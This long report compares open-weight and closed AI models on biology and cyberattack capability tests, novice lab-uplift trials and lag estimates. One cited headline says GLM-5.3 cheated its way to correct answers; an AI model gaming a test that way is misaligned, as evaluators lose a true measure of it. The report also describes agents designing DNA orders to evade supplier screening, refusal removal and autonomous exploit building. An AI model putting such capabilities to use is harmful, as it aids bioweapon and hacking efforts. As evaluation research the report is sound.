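RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion after testing several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, described the models' capabilities in an October 2026 interview as "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Guerra didn't name the models or give scores. "Comparable" could describe a model level with the best closed one or six months behind it, so the finding supports a short lag but doesn't show how long it is.

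SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead of open-weight ones. That figure seems to measure general ability, and it matches Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, points out that Epoch AI's definition of catching up is generous. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. A model that is probably still weaker can therefore pass, so the true lag is likely longer. Closed developers also have stronger, unreleased models.

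CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests a six-month lag in overall ability but adds little on biology. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions to see whether it would answer and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct.

All of these findings are consistent with a lag of four to six months in biology. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it probably has at least as much biology knowledge, but its extra training focused on other skills. Kimi K3 and Ergo have different base models, and their biology scores could be quite different.

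### The other knowledge tests

A single virology test covers only a small part of the knowledge relevant to a biological-weapons threshold. SecureBio's other three knowledge tests are text-only, so they suit most open-weight models better. In its study, OpenAI ran all four tests on gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images | 52.0% |
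| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on a few groups of viruses that worry experts most | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% |

World-Class Biology has 96 questions with free-form answers. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid. Guessing is harder than on a multiple-choice test, but the score depends more on the graders' judgement.

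A model's score can also vary by several points between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at around 59%, but its pre-release version had scored 53.2%. This six-point difference between two results for the same closed model is larger than the gap of 3 to 5 points that OpenAI found between gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1. Unless evaluators use the same version and settings throughout, a difference of a few points between an open and a closed model is weak evidence that one is more capable.

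### Agents that do biology on a computer

The knowledge tests don't show whether a model can complete a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks that combine biology and programming. Two were open-weight, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The agents had to design pieces of DNA that fit together, write code for a laboratory robot, and design DNA orders that get past the checks suppliers use to spot dangerous sequences. Each model attempted each task ten times, and a program marked each result against fixed criteria.

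For the human comparison, the researchers hired biologists who had a PhD or similar industry experience and had used the programming language Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours per task and couldn't use AI.

| Task | Experts' average score | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 12 |
| Getting past DNA screening | 22% | 13 |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 9 |

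Every model, including the two open-weight ones, beat the median expert on all three tasks. The closed models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worst at getting past DNA screening, because no published protocol exists and they had to devise their own approach.

The groups of experts were small, and some lost marks through programming mistakes. Current models are very good at programming, so part of their lead reflects programming skill rather than knowledge of biology. A biologist working with a programmer would be a tougher and more realistic comparison. Liu and colleagues also note that the three tasks cover only some of the steps from having a computer to obtaining a dangerous piece of DNA.

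Going offline would affect these tasks differently, because the agents had web search for the robot and screening tasks but only a command line and Python for designing DNA pieces. Results on the design task should therefore carry over to an offline copy if the user has the right software installed and enough memory to run the model without heavy compression.

Another SecureBio agent test, ABLE, has a language model operate specialised AI programs for designing proteins. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, 2026) found that agents could take the first steps in using such programs. This ability could reduce the expertise a user needs, but the researchers call for more testing of whether agents can carry out a design.

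### What beating the experts no longer tells us

In February 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro became the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT, before any of the models in the score table came out. Models described as "better than experts" therefore differ widely in ability, and the description isn't enough to identify which of them have crossed a threshold. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both beat every expert who took the test, so even the share of experts beaten no longer separates them.

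The best model in the table gets barely half the VCT questions right, so there is still room for higher scores. Scores on other tests are already close to the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9% and GPT-5.5 at 95.5%. The 0.5-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is well within the margin of error.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, looked for the questions that still separate models. They used item response theory, the same method as CAISI. In its simplest version, the information that one question gives about a model's ability is:

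information = p × (1 − p)

The amount we learn about a model's ability from one question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting the question right. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.0475 when p is 95%, so it takes about five of the easier questions to learn as much as one of the harder ones. A test full of easy questions can therefore have hundreds of items and still be bad at ranking the best models.

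Ellison and colleagues found that many biology questions no longer give useful information, but a group of difficult ones still does. Recent progress is concentrated in those difficult questions, which researchers also think are the most relevant to real risks. A test's average score can hide this progress. If a new model improves from 20% to 60% on the hardest tenth of the questions and stays the same on the rest, its overall score rises by only 4 points. An open-weight model could therefore have an average score close to a closed model's and still be far behind on the questions that matter most for a threshold.

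Harder questions will also eventually become difficult to grade, because experts have to write the answers. SecureBio has already found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagree with the VCT's answer key. If the key is wrong, the models lose marks for correct answers. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes measuring AI that exceeds all human experts as one of the field's most pressing problems.

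### Questions that models may have seen before

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then repeat a remembered answer instead of working one out. SecureBio reduces this risk by keeping three of its knowledge tests private (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*).

Test questions are easier to keep private when the model is open-weight. To test a hosted model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never received the questions.

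CAISI's software tests show that the gap between two models can be much larger on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On CAISI's scale, the gap was about 60 points on the public test and 280 on the private one.

Contamination may not explain all of that difference, because the two tests involve different kinds of programming. But if biology scores follow the same pattern, public tests make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. That is a reason to trust SecureBio's private tests more than GPQA Diamond when estimating how far open-weight models lag in biology.

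### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Refusals also distort the comparison, usually by making closed models look less capable. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. A model that refused that many and got two thirds of the rest right would score 43% if refusals counted as errors. An open-weight model that answered every question and got half right would score higher, despite being less accurate on the questions it answered.

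SecureBio deals with this by also reporting scores on only the questions a model answered. This works well when a model refuses few questions, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the same test. Its corrected score is based on fewer than a tenth of the questions, which may be easier or harder than the ones it refused.

The problem was even worse on the DNA screening task in ABC-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, so they have no corrected scores. The open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused. The test therefore can't measure how far they were behind the three closed models in ability, but someone using the models as released would have got more help with this task from the open-weight ones.

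An open-weight model's score without refusals is the better estimate of the worst case, as it was for gpt-oss on OpenAI's written threat questions.

Even deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the DNA screening task, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. Scoring those attempts as zero or excluding them would leave that help out of the results.

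## Do high biology scores mean that a novice could do the laboratory work?

High biology scores didn't mean this for the models of mid-2025. In the largest public trial of its kind, novices with AI models weren't measurably more likely to complete a set of virology tasks in a real laboratory than novices with only the internet. In another study, though, models greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions on a computer. Developers' lower biological thresholds are about how much a model helps novices, so the laboratory trial is a closer test of whether a model has reached them than any benchmark.

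### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods involved. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

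Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, from June to August 2025, to work on five tasks. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory without instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The virus they worked with was harmless. Three of the tasks, which the researchers call the core tasks, model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people who had AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives success rates for each task. The last column shows the ratios that Hong and colleagues calculated. A ratio of 1 means that models made no difference.

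| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

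None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant, with 80% of those with models succeeding against 63% of those without. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The cell culture results are the best evidence in the trial that models helped, but they could still be due to chance because Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

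People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped pay for the trial. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by registering their main analysis in advance and having the results judged by people who didn't know which group each sample came from.

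### What a trial of this size can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. In both cases, the expected success rate with models was a little over twice the rate without them.

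The confidence interval for the core tasks runs up to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. Successes were so rare that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making novices five times as likely to succeed. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but the estimate fits the pattern in the table better than "no effect" does.

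An average can also hide a large benefit for a few people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience, more AI experience or better reasoning scores gained more from the models. They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

### Why the same models look better at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists had scored about 22%, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models.

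Even so, novices with models usually did worse than the best model working alone. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. They beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%, but that comparison used only 18 questions, and a few participants had found them online.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices trusted the models too little. About half were unsure what to do when models disagreed, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice, even on tasks with no laboratory work. On written questions, though, a novice could close much of the gap with the model's own score by copying its answers.

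Parts of the study were small. Ten people, mostly with arts or social science backgrounds, answered all the question-and-answer tests, and usually only two people tried each question. One result suggests that much of the benefit of using models came from finding information. On a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, the group with models scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%, a difference that wasn't significant.

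### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that models can supply the biological knowledge but not the manual skill a novice needs. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this by examining the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method at a computer before assembling anything by hand.

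In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with models had asked for materials, and 56 of those appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested extra pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, the numbers changed:

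| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 had made a wrong choice that manual skill could not have fixed. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice at this point. Among people who chose correctly, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on stage, rather than the 21% that the original data implied.

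If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task. That is 32%, or roughly 1.75 times the internet group's 18%. The estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also warn that some of those who chose incorrectly might have failed at the hands-on work anyway. Practical skill remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still didn't finish.

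### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biosecurity experts have often seen tacit knowledge, such as knowing from experience whether cells look healthy, as a barrier to biological weapons because a novice can't get it from a document.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this view in a 2025 RAND report, arguing that much of this supposedly tacit skill consists of steps a model can explain in words. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes the report's conclusion that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development".

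In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on SecureBio's laboratory experience to argue that tacit knowledge shouldn't be treated as a single barrier, because some parts of it are much easier to learn than others. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They put learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented at years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, which large numbers of students learn.

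The trial supports part of this argument. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find cell culture hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it. That group had no AI, so its success is better evidence that the barrier was already low than that models lower it.

Critics reply that laboratory skill is only one of many things an attacker needs. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, adds that having the skills doesn't mean wanting to use them. This is reassuring about trained biologists but less informative about people who want to cause harm and lack the training, who are the main concern behind thresholds for novice uplift.

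A stronger objection is that an attack can fail at many points. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, gives the example of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which made the nerve agent sarin but didn't work out how to release it effectively. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, far fewer than it could have. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks did only part of what a real project would require.

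How reassuring this is depends on how many stages a model helps with. Suppose a project has five independent stages and a novice has a 50% chance of passing each, so the chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance to 80% at one stage, the overall chance rises only to 5%, but if it does so at every stage, the overall chance rises to 33%.

SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side. AI may help with the operational side too, since planning and logistics mostly involve working with text. The critics are right that the evidence so far doesn't show that AI helps at every stage of an attack, but evaluators have mostly tested the laboratory stages.

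Impressive answers don't show that a novice could do the laboratory work either. Futurism reports that David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, was disturbed by what a chatbot told him while he was testing it for its developer. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford responded that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view, but the cloning task supports it, because participants got fluent advice that was often wrong and many didn't notice.

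### What this means for an offline user

Hong and colleagues name only closed models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few weeks of the study and blocked models from other companies. Zhang and colleagues also name only closed models. Their participants could use some others, but they give no separate result for an open-weight model.

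The nearest open-weight equivalent is the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, which roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. A novice running it on a laptop would probably have got no more help in this laboratory than the participants did, and possibly less, because gpt-oss can't process images and 60% of the participants with models uploaded them.

An offline copy also can't replace the rest of the internet. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Nobody used a model without the internet, so the trial measured only what models add to ordinary web resources. Someone with an offline model can still watch videos on a phone.

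The ability to remove an open-weight model's refusals would have mattered little in either study, because Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and 89.6% of participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. A model that always answers probably gives a malicious user more of an advantage now, because some later closed models refuse a large share of sensitive biology questions.

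However, the extra mistakes made by a small or heavily compressed model could hinder a novice more than an expert. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A novice may therefore spend weeks on a bad suggestion that an expert could discard in minutes.

### Why the result may not hold for newer models

If open-weight models are four to six months behind closed ones in biology, the best of them are already more capable than the models used in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly written prompts. This shows that the advice has improved, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial measuring how much more a novice can do with it.

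Findings about AI models often go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. Of the effects, 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures that newer models had overcome. Queen and Zou didn't repeat the laboratory trial, but wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use is the same kind of failure.

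Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models improve. It also suggests extending the method to people with more training, such as PhD students, and to specialised biological design tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with extra software built around them.

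## How close are open-weight models to thresholds for cyberattack?

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, probably meets part of OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability. In September 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of human attention. None of the 2026 tests suggests that an open-weight model is close to Critical. The evidence on attacks against whole company networks is weaker, because most test networks have no defenders.

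### What the tests measure

In 2025, open-weight models were far behind closed models at hacking. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports CAISI's results on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, a gap of about 250 points on CAISI's scale.

Closed models then improved so fast that older tests could no longer distinguish the best ones. Epoch AI noted in June 2026 that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the evidence since then comes from three kinds of harder tests.

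The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a set of narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking encryption. It uses 70 of them to compare models over time:

| Level | Experience a person would usually need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical job but little security knowledge | 18 |
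| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight tasks are at the top level, so the average score depends mostly on tasks that a mid-career professional could do.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a program. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the developers' fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. For each flaw there are 16 flags to capture. The early ones reward small steps, such as making the program crash, and the last ones require arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any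 code the attacker chooses. CAISI's score is the share of all the flags that a model captures:

score = flags captured ÷ (41 × 16)

A model could therefore score 50% without completing a single attack, though complete attacks matter more for safety. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was that it could manage the separate stages and also join them into a whole attack.

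"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. UK AISI's experts built it with about 20 machines in four connected sections. A full attack takes 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. Evaluators usually run each model ten times and report the average number of steps it completes.

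### How far behind were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in cyber capability. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

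The lag was shortest on the narrow tasks. At all four skill levels, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range understates its lag.

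The institute gives the network results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The second problem is easier for an attacker to fix, since a person can redirect the model.

CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 came from largely different tests, which makes the figure more credible. In CAISI's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, while Opus 4.8, a closed model on general sale, captured 38.1%. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models for these tests, so members of the public would have got less help from Opus 4.8.

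At the developers' list prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs would help little if it always stalls at the same step.

These prices are for hosted models. For someone working offline, the main burden is time. Most of the tokens in a long run are probably text the model rereads, but if a tenth of the 100 million were new, generating them at the speed Unsloth got from GLM-5.2 on a Mac would take more than five days.

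UK AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would keep pace with closed models. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

### Kimi K3 completes a simulated attack

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

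K3 also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably it could do this, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from less than 1% to about 45%.

Closed models were already more reliable. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

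K3 did worse at writing exploits. It captured 32% of the flags on ExploitBench but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3 was much closer to the closed models at getting through a weak network than at breaking a modern browser engine, which takes different skills. The security company Irregular found something similar when it ran its own copy of the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's report, describes K3 as particularly good at extending partial access into a complete attack.

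K3's general cyber ability is uncertain because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone. They could run only some of their tests, given how the model was hosted. If K3 is unusually weak at browser exploits, the estimate is too low.

### GLM-5.3 draws level with Mythos Preview

Three weeks after the K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it held back for two weeks because of its cyber skills. CAISI published an assessment of the model on 17 September. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the American frontier on its combined tests.

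Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview partly because of that ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is too small to show that either model is better.

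Anthropic also has an internal test in which a model must take control of what a program does next. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. According to Kumari, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also scored zero. The sample had 100 tasks, so GLM-5.3 solved only four, but this is still notable because GLM-5.2, built on the same base model, solved none.

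Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to doubt its result, and Tom's Hardware speculates that closed developers are turning against open-weight models because they are losing customers to them. Z.ai's own high scores don't remove that doubt, because Z.ai also gains if people think its model is powerful. CAISI sells no models, so its result is a better check, and it is consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, just over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a model that matched Mythos Preview in August was about four months behind, as CAISI found. Although "Mythos-class" sounds much more alarming, it describes nearly the same level of ability here as "four months behind".

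### One benchmark, several scores

The published ExploitBench results for these models look consistent only when we separate partial credit from complete attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact flag scores from the joint assessment, and the table lists them beside the other results.

| Model | Who measured it | Flags captured | Complete exploits |
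|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4% | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24.4% | None |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% | Not given |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Not given | 50 of 410 |
| Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57.2% | Not given |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Not given | 56 of 410 |
| Best American models, July | UK AISI and CAISI | 76.2% | 20 of 41 on average |

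GLM-5.3 could plausibly have scored both 54.4% and 12%, because most of its flags came from attacks it didn't finish. It is slightly behind Mythos Preview on both measures. It is much further behind the best closed models of July, which completed about half of their attacks. That comparison is rough because Anthropic's definition of a complete exploit may differ from the institutes'.

Scores also depend on the testing setup. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one a few weeks later, a difference more than three times CAISI's margin of error. CAISI had rewritten the benchmark to run on different testing software. A gap of two or three points between scores from different evaluators is therefore very weak evidence that one model is more capable. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more reliable because both scores come from the same assessment.

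Evaluators also disagree about the length of the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index and estimates a lag two to three months longer than CAISI's. The disagreement about the model's ability may be much smaller than that suggests, because closed models improved suddenly between Opus 4.6, released in February, and Mythos Preview, released in April. GLM-5.3's lag is four months if an index places it just above Mythos Preview, but over six months if an index places it just below, because it has then matched only February's frontier.

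### What GLM-5.3 did with unknown flaws

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its fix, so it realistically tests attacks on people who haven't updated their software. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, and defenders have no fix for it.

Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 in an isolated environment to test whether it could find and exploit flaws in real software. In one session of about a day, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. They reported the browser flaws to the maintainers.

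These case studies don't establish a success rate, and an expert chose the targets. A novice might not know where to look or recognise a promising result. Even so, the human work took less than an hour.

Another session is more relevant to people who want to run a model at home because it used the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and it built a working attack in eight hours with 20 minutes of human attention. So Flash kept a useful amount of the larger model's hacking ability, though Anthropic's test doesn't show how well a compressed copy would perform on a desktop.

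The work would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Tom's Hardware argues that self-hosting is a much bigger obstacle. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens with the full GLM-5.3 on eight rented H200 chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That calculation assumes that the model writes every token from scratch and that the server handles only one request at a time. The same article estimates that the $20.40 job used 100 to 300 million tokens. Flash is smaller than the full model, but that can't explain a 400-fold difference in price, so the rental figure is probably far too high for this kind of work.

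### Longer attacks

GLM-5.3's skill with exploits doesn't fully carry over to long attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes Irregular's October test of the model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

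The best closed models are far ahead on this kind of test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though the scenarios weren't identical to those used to test GLM-5.3.

A test by the evaluation company Vals, published in November, makes the gap look much smaller. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals in two simulated company networks, while a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved users achieved 81%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 goals and GPT-6 Sol 27. Each DeepSeek run cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for the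 OpenAI model.

Scoring explains part of the difference between the Irregular and Vals results. Vals gave credit for each goal, while Irregular counted only completed attacks. In a ten-step attack where every step must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the attack 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 90% per step, it completes only 35%. A gap of 8 percentage points on a test that counts steps would therefore become a gap of 47 points on a test that counts completed attacks. An attacker who wants stolen data or a ransom usually needs the completed attack, unless a person can take over where the model fails.

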